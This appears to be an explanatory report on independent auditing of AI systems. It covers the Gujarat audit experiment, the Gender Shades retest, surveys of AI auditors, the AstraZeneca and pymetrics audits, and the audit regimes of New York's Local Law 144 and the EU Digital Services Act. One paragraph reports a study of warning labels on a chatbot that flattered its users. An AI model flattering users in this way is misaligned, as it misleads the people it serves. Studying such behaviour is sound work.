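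The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider the high readings genuine because those plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution.

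### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot show which change made auditors more honest, because the plants under the new rules got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the repeat checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

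Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect. When it began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. Extra income alone probably doesn't explain the honest reporting, because audit firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money in either case and still reported differently.

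Gujarat reformed its audits statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie (2019), which supported the original study, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. Plants can therefore no longer choose their auditor or bargain over the fee, but they still pay it, whereas in the experiment the money came from a central fund.

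### What carries over to AI

A vendor that hires the auditor of its own screening tool creates the same conflict of interest. A regulator could assign auditors to vendors at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. However, AI regulation mostly lacks the advantages Gujarat had: numerical limits, standard ways of measuring pollutants, dozens of certified audit firms and a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off. Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable, but a specialist in face analysis may know little about ranking CVs.

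Repeat checks would also require the vendor to keep the tested version available, because at 400 updates a year, a second team arriving ten days later would find a tool about 11 versions newer. More honest audits might change little if nobody penalised bad results. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were the ones at most risk of severe penalties.

No randomised study has tested whether AI audits reduce harm. Such a study would need many participants. Suppose researchers audited a random half of a group of vendors and measured one outcome for each vendor, such as the share of suitable women whom its tool overlooked. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, they would need about

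(2 × (1.96 + 0.84) / 0.21)² ≈ 711 vendors.

A study that randomised employers instead of vendors would be easier to recruit for, although employers who bought the same tool would encounter many of the same faults.

### Face-analysis products after a public audit

The closest evidence for AI comes from the repeat of the *Gender Shades* test. In August 2018, for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three products named in the first audit, using the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

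| Product | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The comparison shows that the three named products improved and then made fewer errors than the other two. It is also good evidence that companies could fix the problem within months. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which suggests that the audit prompted the changes. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the first audit, and by no more than 0.3 percentage points for lighter-skinned men. That looks like a response to the audit's main finding, although the products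 already made very few errors on lighter-skinned men.

The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement the audit caused. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers did not choose the named companies at random, and those companies might have released better versions without the audit. Kairos had also responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the audit had affected a company in the comparison group.

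A fall in the error rate for guessing gender is also only indirect evidence of less harm, because the improvement may not carry over to software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined such software in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

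IBM's own retest illustrates why outsiders should repeat a company's measurements. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only its software's answers with a confidence score above 99%.

### How people read labels and certificates

Companies have more reason to respond to an audit if customers care about the result. Recent experiments have tested whether customers care by using short labels and descriptions, which are much simpler than an audit report.

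Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four advisers: a certified human, an AI program with no information on its quality, the same program with a certificate from the testing organisation TÜV, or the same program with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

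| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The differences between the three groups in trust and investment were not statistically significant, but with about 130 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The results are compatible with people investing anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more in the verified program than in the one without information. The money was also imaginary, and the text about the certificate included a warning, seldom found in real advertisements, that it did not ensure that the program worked correctly.

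People who saw the verified program felt they understood it better than those who had no quality information. Participants later learned whether the adviser had made or lost money, and this news changed their trust ratings substantially, more than the label did. Applicants and employers rarely get such clear feedback on a hiring tool, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

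Other labels have changed people's impressions more than their decisions. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that used one word or the other. "Trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. A certificate that uses the word could therefore give an impression of benevolence that an audit of the car's software does not support.

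*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users, with participants discussing a real personal dilemma with it. A label stating only that the chatbot was an AI did not significantly change how they saw it. Explicit warnings about the flattery or its effects lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and they said they were slightly less likely to use it again. The warnings had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

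Readers can also assume a label covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of a seal for online shops that covered business and security practices but led customers to expect better products. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study on AI labels, one participant wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others thought access to the certification method would let them check for themselves. None of these experiments gave people a full audit report or tested whether they could tell a well-supported conclusion from a weak one.

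### Lessons from audits in other fields

If readers cannot judge an audit's quality, someone else has to supervise the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and food safety, mostly in the United States, and reviews the evidence on how to design them.

On auditor selection, the review cites studies of car emissions tests in which owners avoided garages that failed their cars, which rewards lenient inspectors. Garages with more opportunities to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. The review cites the Gujarat experiment as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common fund pays for them. This overstates the effect of payment, because the experiment also changed several other things.

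An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors could reduce this leniency, but the evidence for rotation is mixed because a new auditor has to learn how the organisation works.

Access also affects audit quality. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated the hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods, so an inspector who announces a visit may see unusually good conditions. Auditors from the accounting firm PwC missed serious violations in supply-chain audits, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews.

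Even honest auditors can disagree. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Evidence on government licensing of professionals is weaker, and Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body, combined with public oversight.

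The review models that oversight on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Its inspections improved audit quality, partly because weaker auditors left the market. A similar board for AI could set rules on independence and discipline auditors who break them. The review also recommends a register with at least a summary of every audit, so that a company cannot hide an unfavourable one. However, the evidence on publication is mixed. Public restaurant grades improved compliance in some places but led to inflated grades in others.

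Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their review is selective and that the parts of an audit system may depend on one another. For example, better access may help only if the auditor is also independent.

### Who should choose and pay

There is a reasonable case for letting the auditee choose and pay the auditor. The company that profits from a system bears the cost of checking it, and audits can start before a government has set up a fund or hired inspectors. The company can also choose an auditor with the right expertise and keep it long enough to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues accept that yearly reassignment may not suit financial audits for this reason, and suggest longer assignments. Auditors also have reputations to protect. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that firms known for accuracy could charge more, although this had plainly not been enough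 to make auditors report honestly.

| Who chooses | Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Auditee | Gujarat before the reform | Can pick a suitable specialist | Auditor has a reason to please the client |
| Random assignment | Auditee, at a fixed price | Gujarat since 2015 | Auditee cannot reward leniency with repeat business | Auditor may lack the right expertise |
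| Random assignment | Central fund | The Gujarat experiment | No fee passes from auditee to auditor | Someone has to finance the fund |
| Readers of the report | Readers | Some credit rating agencies | Auditor's clients want accurate information | People who cannot pay, such as rejected applicants, have little influence |
| Government | Taxpayers | US nursing home inspections | Inspectors can have legal powers of access | Agencies may lack staff and AI expertise |

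Credit ratings offer some evidence on having the readers of an assessment pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to having auditees pay their auditors. Meanwhile, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contract terms so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an oversight body, modelled on the American accounting board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

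The hypothetical employer could adopt some of these safeguards without a new law. Its board could appoint the audit firm for three years at a fee agreed in advance, and pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the tests. Recruitment managers would then have no say in whether the auditor kept the contract.

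## Interviews with auditors and reports of single audits

An employer's board can appoint an independent auditor and still know little about how an AI audit will proceed. The best accounts of how these audits are done come from surveys and interviews with auditors, and from reports of single audits by people who took part in them or observed them.

### What auditors report

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues listed 438 people and 189 organisations with some involvement in AI auditing. They held ten interviews and received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

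Only 7% of these auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards," said the head of internal audit at a social media company. Practice has since started to converge on the EU AI Act and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) by Schiff and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite. Kim and colleagues consider both too broad to determine what an auditor should check, and people they interviewed for their 2026 paper still described AI governance as internal and improvised case by case.

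The survey also asked auditors what they needed and could not get.

| Unmet need | Auditors reporting it |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems by a set date | 28 of 43 |
| Power to require changes before release | 23 of 43 |
| Reports of harm after release | 18 of 43 |
| Freedom to publish a report | 16 of 43 |
| Access to people who use or will use the system | 15 of 43 |
| Access to the system's technical inputs | 15 of 43 |
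| Access to the people who build or deploy it | 10 of 43 |

Access depended heavily on the auditor's position. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of contractors and 50% of auditors with no contract did. The groups were very small, with at most 16 people in each, but the auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had similar complaints.

Many audits never begin. Auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees blamed company lawyers, who reason that a firm is safer if it does not know how much its model discriminates. An employer that measures the gap between men's and women's scores can no longer claim in court that it did not know about it.

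Most respondents (82%) wanted the law to require some disclosure of audit results. But of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality agreements explain some of the missing links. The survey's anonymity may explain more, because a link to an audit report can reveal who wrote it. Auditors therefore probably publish their work and talk to affected people more often than these figures suggest.

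The clearest finding is that four in five auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. The exact share is uncertain, but no plausible correction would make ignored recommendations rare. Even a random sample of 43 would give the figures in the table a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and these auditors were volunteers, mostly from the United States and Europe.

### Why many audits change little

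In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) examined the consequences of audits by reviewing 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, as well as work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They counted as an audit any independent evaluation meant to hold someone accountable, such as a newspaper investigation. They concluded that only some audits lead to results such as a fine, a redesign or the withdrawal of a product.

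Their successful cases come largely from outside universities. Journalists' investigations helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. Britain's Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Academic audits of products mostly identified faults, and few called for specific changes. About a third of their abstracts mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability.

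Birhane and colleagues argue that what an auditor targets and demands matters more than when the audit takes place or whether the auditor works inside the company. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from this that auditors need to explain why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve, as well as how they will do it. For example, a general finding that hiring tools can disadvantage women gives a regulator little to act on, so a more useful report would say that version 212 of a particular tool scores women six points below men and that the vendor should withdraw it.

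This advice is sensible, but it rests on an uneven comparison. Birhane and colleagues searched the academic literature widely, while for journalism they examined two of the most prominent news outlets. Investigations that nobody noticed had little chance of appearing in their review. They also point out that academic audits may take years to have an effect. A fairer test would follow a set of academic audits and a set of journalistic ones from publication, including those that fail.

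An audit of the hiring-software company HireVue shows what can go wrong when a company controls its own audit. HireVue commissioned the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, it put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement and was criticized for misrepresenting the results. HireVue stopped using facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced changes only after a campaign group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics call using an audit to look accountable "audit-washing".

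### AstraZeneca's audit of its own principles

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca let two outside researchers observe an audit. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford. The researchers describe their work as independent but acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report good news.

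In the last quarter of 2021, a professional services firm audited AstraZeneca against the company's own AI principles, published in November 2020, which require its systems to be fair, explainable and secure, among other things. The firm examined the company's governance and then looked at selected AI projects in depth. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents, but did not test any model or review any code or datasets. This surprised some employees, one of whom asked what the exercise had to do with AI.

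The first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared extra paperwork for methods they had used for years. AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples. The rules did not cover an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial.

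The list helped individual managers, but AstraZeneca still lacked a complete inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify and select the projects they examined closely. A manager could have left out the most worrying project without lying. The hypothetical employer's auditor could sample updates at random only because the vendor's release log listed them all.

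AstraZeneca's divisions also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, took it to mean harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The company had spent more than six months writing the principles and another year spreading them, yet parts of it still did not know about the compliance document when the auditors arrived.

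The auditors asked how AstraZeneca's teams had collected and cleaned their training data, but for some purchased systems only an outside partner knew. One employee had asked for the data and failed to get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its rules strictly only to systems it builds itself, teams may move risky projects to suppliers. They recommend adding the same requirements to purchasing decisions and contracts.

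The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly equivalent to four people working full time, even though it included no technical tests. A small employer could hardly afford that. The prospect of the audit prompted managers to discuss the principles and set up procedures, although some staff felt that preparing for the auditors had become an end in itself. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became safer or fairer. They accept that such an audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but cannot establish the effects of systems that keep learning after release.

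### The audit of pymetrics

An audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics took almost the opposite approach, inspecting code closely within a very narrow scope. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how job applicants play 12 short games derived from psychological studies, and a model compares their play with that of an employer's best current staff. The company promised that every model passed the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines before release. Under this rule, the group with the lowest pass rate must pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest.

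In summer 2020, four researchers from Northeastern University examined whether

- the code applied the rule correctly;
- the model used applicants' sex or ethnicity as an input;
- a client could get a biased model past the check by supplying distorted data;
- the company had safeguards against careless or malicious staff;
- the way it prepared data could make the check misleading.

The company gave the researchers source code, internal manuals and the working files for seven completed client projects, one of them with its full data. It had picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months. The researchers kept their test methods secret and later watched an employee train and release a model, to confirm that the company used the code they had seen.

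They found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the model did not use sex or ethnicity as an input. They tried and failed to get a biased model through by manipulating the training data. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the middle value for all players. The researchers found that some groups had more gaps than others, so this might have hidden a difference between them. They repeated the fairness check with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed at any cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

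The main weakness was the process's dependence on employees, because the software did not prevent them from releasing a model without running the check. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the researchers judged a reasonable safeguard. An accountant giving reasonable assurance on this point would also need to sample completed checklists from across the year.

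The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of sex and ethnicity. A tool could, for example, recommend 40% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of black men and 30% of black women, with equal numbers in each group. The rate would be 45% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.89, and the comparison by ethnicity would give the same ratio. The tool would pass both checks, although it recommended black women only 60% as often as white women or black men.

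The audit also did not examine whether the games predict who will do a job well. The researchers could not directly check whether the players in the company's fairness test resembled real applicants, so they relied partly on the company's own study. An employer could still conclude from the audit that the standard process included a working fairness check in summer 2020.

### The dispute over independence

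The company pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe an open letter in which many researchers in the field criticised pymetrics for marketing the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit".

Wilson and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Pymetrics paid the university the full amount as a grant before seeing the findings. The contract allowed the researchers to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. According to the paper, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not change the audit's methods or results. The researchers published the contract and budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*. A separate report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*,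 lists only the four university researchers as authors.

Auditees also pay accountants and certifiers, so payment alone does not settle whether an audit is independent. Joint authorship is harder to defend, because the chief executive's name on the paper gives readers good reason to doubt the auditors' independence. Wilson and colleagues' own term, "cooperative audit", is more accurate than "third-party audit". Even so, they published their exclusions and terms in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them, which readers of the HireVue report could not easily do.

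### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of audit in a four-part procedure that outside assessors could use on any AI system.

The first is a responsibility matrix, which sets six roles against the stages of a system's life, from the decision to build it through to monitoring. The roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The assessor lists the people in each role and records what they were responsible for at each stage. For the screening tool, the assessor might find that nobody at the employer was responsible for monitoring scores after an update.

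The second part is an interview protocol with questions for each role at each stage, such as what the person was responsible for and which tools or procedures they used. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

The assessor then fills in a maturity matrix with 41 topics, scoring process and outcome separately for each, from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). On harm prevention, for instance, the process score depends on whether the team has planned how to respond if the model causes harm. The outcome score depends on whether a working response exists, including a tested way to return to an earlier version. A vendor with an excellent but untested plan would score well on process and poorly on outcome.

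Finally, the assessor writes a report with recommendations and a grade for each stage.

| Grade | Meaning | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not enough access to judge | The assessor could not score a topic for lack of access |
| 2 | Below the industry's basic expectations | At least one score is 1 |
| 3 | Meets basic expectations but not best practice | The lowest score is 2 |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every score is 3 or 4 |

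The whole system receives the grade of its worst stage, and refusing to disclose a test leads to grade 1. A vendor therefore cannot improve its result by hiding a bad test. Grade 1 resembles an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, but a hurried reader could easily mistake "1 out of 4" for a verdict on the system's quality.

Under this rule, a single score of 1 among the 82 gives a system the same overall grade as 82 scores of 1, so a buyer would need to read the individual scores. A system can also get the top grade without any "industry-leading" scores. Many scores depend on words such as "some" and "most". One assessor might decide that the vendor had consulted most of the relevant people, and another only some of them, which could change the grade. Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues consulted thought that such differences in judgement, among other causes, could lead to errors.

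### Two pilots and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried their method on two systems. One was a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. They interviewed four people and learned that leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and one interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

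The second system, which was still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The team interviewed seven people, including three end users. One user wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three development teams had worked on the project in succession, and staff struggled to answer questions about decisions made long ago. Based on both pilots, Kim and colleagues recommend assessing a project while it is still an idea, when people remember their reasons and can easily drop it.

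The pilots tested only part of the method. The team collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so it could not check interviewees' accounts against records. Under the framework's rules, an assessor who was refused such material would have to give both systems grade 1. The team also used what it learned from the first system to design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same system, so a good fit there is weaker evidence for the matrix. It interviewed nobody seeking housing, and one end user doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions.

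The six experts worked for financial companies, a car maker and a non-profit organisation. After a ten-minute presentation, most found the framework complete and easy to learn, and one welcomed the separate scores because people "fight over" whether to examine process or outcomes. The same expert thought the framework less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another found it too high-level. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. None of the six had used the framework on a system, so their views are informed first impressions.

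Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They have not shown that organisations follow the recommendations or that following them improves systems. Their funding came from a US government institute and from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. This is another reason to want the framework tested by people who did not design it.

### How far single cases can be trusted

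Case studies are a good way to find out how audits fail. One well-described case is enough to show how auditors without an inventory have to let the auditee choose the projects. A few cases also have a reasonable chance of revealing common problems. If 30% of organisations have a particular weakness, three randomly chosen cases will include at least one of them about two thirds of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66).

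Interviews with auditors and reports of single audits are poor at showing how common a problem is. Staff turnover caused gaps in knowledge in both Carnegie Mellon pilots, but even if only 22% of AI projects had this problem, two randomly chosen projects would both have it about 5% of the time. Interviewing more people at the same company adds detail about that company but doesn't make it more representative of other companies.

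AstraZeneca and pymetrics also agreed to let researchers in and publish what they saw. Companies with more to hide could refuse, so reports of single audits probably understate how hard it is to get access. The people who write these reports often designed the method or depended on the auditee's goodwill, and may describe a useful conversation as a successful audit. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the Carnegie Mellon framework works by following teams that use it and teams that keep their existing practices, and comparing what happens to their AI systems over time.

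## What happened where audits became compulsory: New York hiring tools and large EU platforms

AstraZeneca and pymetrics chose to be audited, but two laws now make audits compulsory for some companies. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, and the European Union requires a yearly audit of the largest online platforms and search engines. Auditors in New York calculate a few ratios by a fixed formula, while auditors under the EU law have to judge whether a company meets dozens of legal duties, some of which nobody has defined precisely.

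### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly. An employer is covered only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

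An employer with such a tool must obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor every year and post a summary on its website. The employer may pay the auditor, but the auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real* (Thrift, 2026) lists this notice as a duty alongside the audit and the summary.

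The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose that 400 men and 300 women apply to the hypothetical employer, whose software shows recruiters only the applications that score at least 50. If 120 men and 66 women reach that score, the selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the impact ratio for women is

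22% / 30% ≈ 0.73.

The employer must publish this figure, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer can post 0.73 and keep using the tool. Because 0.73 is below the four-fifths threshold, a rejected applicant's lawyer might cite it in a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The law does not require a margin of error either. With so few applicants, the usual 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.95, so the auditor could not tell whether the tool's long-run ratio is above or below 0.8.

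For a tool that scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 205 of 400 men and 145 of 300 women do so. The rates are 51.3% and 48.3%, a ratio of 0.94. An employer that classed its tool this way could publish that ratio even though women's applications reach recruiters only 73% as often as men's.

The auditor must also report ratios by race and ethnicity, and for combined groups such as black women. This would expose the kind of gap that the pymetrics audit left out. But the required figures do not cover age or disability.

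*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude some periods from the historical data if it discloses the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law while building software to automate them. They report problems with data reliability, the coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself. They sell such software, but the example of the two ratios gives some reason to share their concern about the impact ratio.

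### Missing reports

The first large check of compliance was *Null Compliance* (2024) by Lucas Wright and colleagues. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The fact that only 18 of the 391 employers had reports does not establish that the others broke the law. An employer may have no report because it uses no such software, because it has decided that the software's output has too little influence on hiring decisions for the law to apply, or because it ignored its duty. Its website looks the same in all three cases, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Compliance with the audit duty was 100% if only the 18 employers with reports had covered tools, and 4.6% if all 391 did.

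The hypothetical employer could easily claim an exemption by citing its rule that recruiters read every application and arguing that the score never outweighs their view. That argument fails if the software hides applicants who score below 50, but an outsider would need the employer's settings and logs to check whether it does.

The same discretion may also bias which audits are published. Nearly all the reports that Wright and colleagues found gave impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a ratio of 0.6 would also have had a strong reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply, rather than publish the result. The published reports are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

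*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, examines the law from the auditors' side through interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. It concludes that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law left "automated employment decision tool" and "independent auditor" so vague that auditors, vendors and employers settled in practice what the terms meant. Auditors also had difficulty getting data, and the interviewees disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor. The paper distinguishes four roles that auditors had taken on. These findings help explain how two firms could sell quite different services under the same legal name.

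### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city agency had found one.

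The word "potential" matters because the Comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty about coverage as the students. But a few borderline cases can't explain a difference of 17 to one. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

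The agency had particular trouble finding breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary of the review reproduced in 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints do little to solve this, because rejected applicants who never received a notice have little reason to suspect that software ranked their applications, so the worst offenders may be the least likely to attract a complaint.

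The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those used for employment decisions, affect employees. The study could provide evidence that impact ratios cannot, but it does not change who decides whether a tool needs an audit.

### The yearly audit of large platforms

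The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and publishes the list. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT as a search engine and Roblox and Reddit as platforms (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

These companies must assess each year what "systemic risks" their services create, for example to elections, children's wellbeing or freedom of expression, and take measures to reduce them. They also have more specific duties, such as giving users a way to report illegal content, publishing a searchable archive of advertisements and offering at least one recommendation feed that does not use a profile of the user.

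Under Article 37, each company must hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties and with any codes of conduct it has signed. The auditor must have the relevant technical expertise and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. It must not have sold the company non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The company must give the auditor access to the necessary data and premises.

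The Commission sets out the audit method in a delegated regulation, which fills in details of the Act. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the auditor must provide reasonable assurance for the whole audit period. The auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor may also state that it could not reach a conclusion, which corresponds to an accountant's disclaimer.

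If the opinion is not positive, the auditor has to recommend specific measures. Within a month, the company must adopt an audit implementation report setting out what the company will do about each recommendation. It can reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and any alternative measures. It publishes this response with the audit report and its own risk assessment, although it may remove confidential information. Peers explains that the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act.

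### Who audited and what they concluded

The accounting firms Ernst & Young (EY), Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consultancy FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, and the specialist firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited.

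KPMG, which is itself one of the auditors, has counted the conclusions in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

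The overall opinions make the platforms look much worse than the conclusions on individual duties do, because a company that fails one of dozens of duties gets the same overall result as a company that fails twenty. The live-streaming site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion in the second round.

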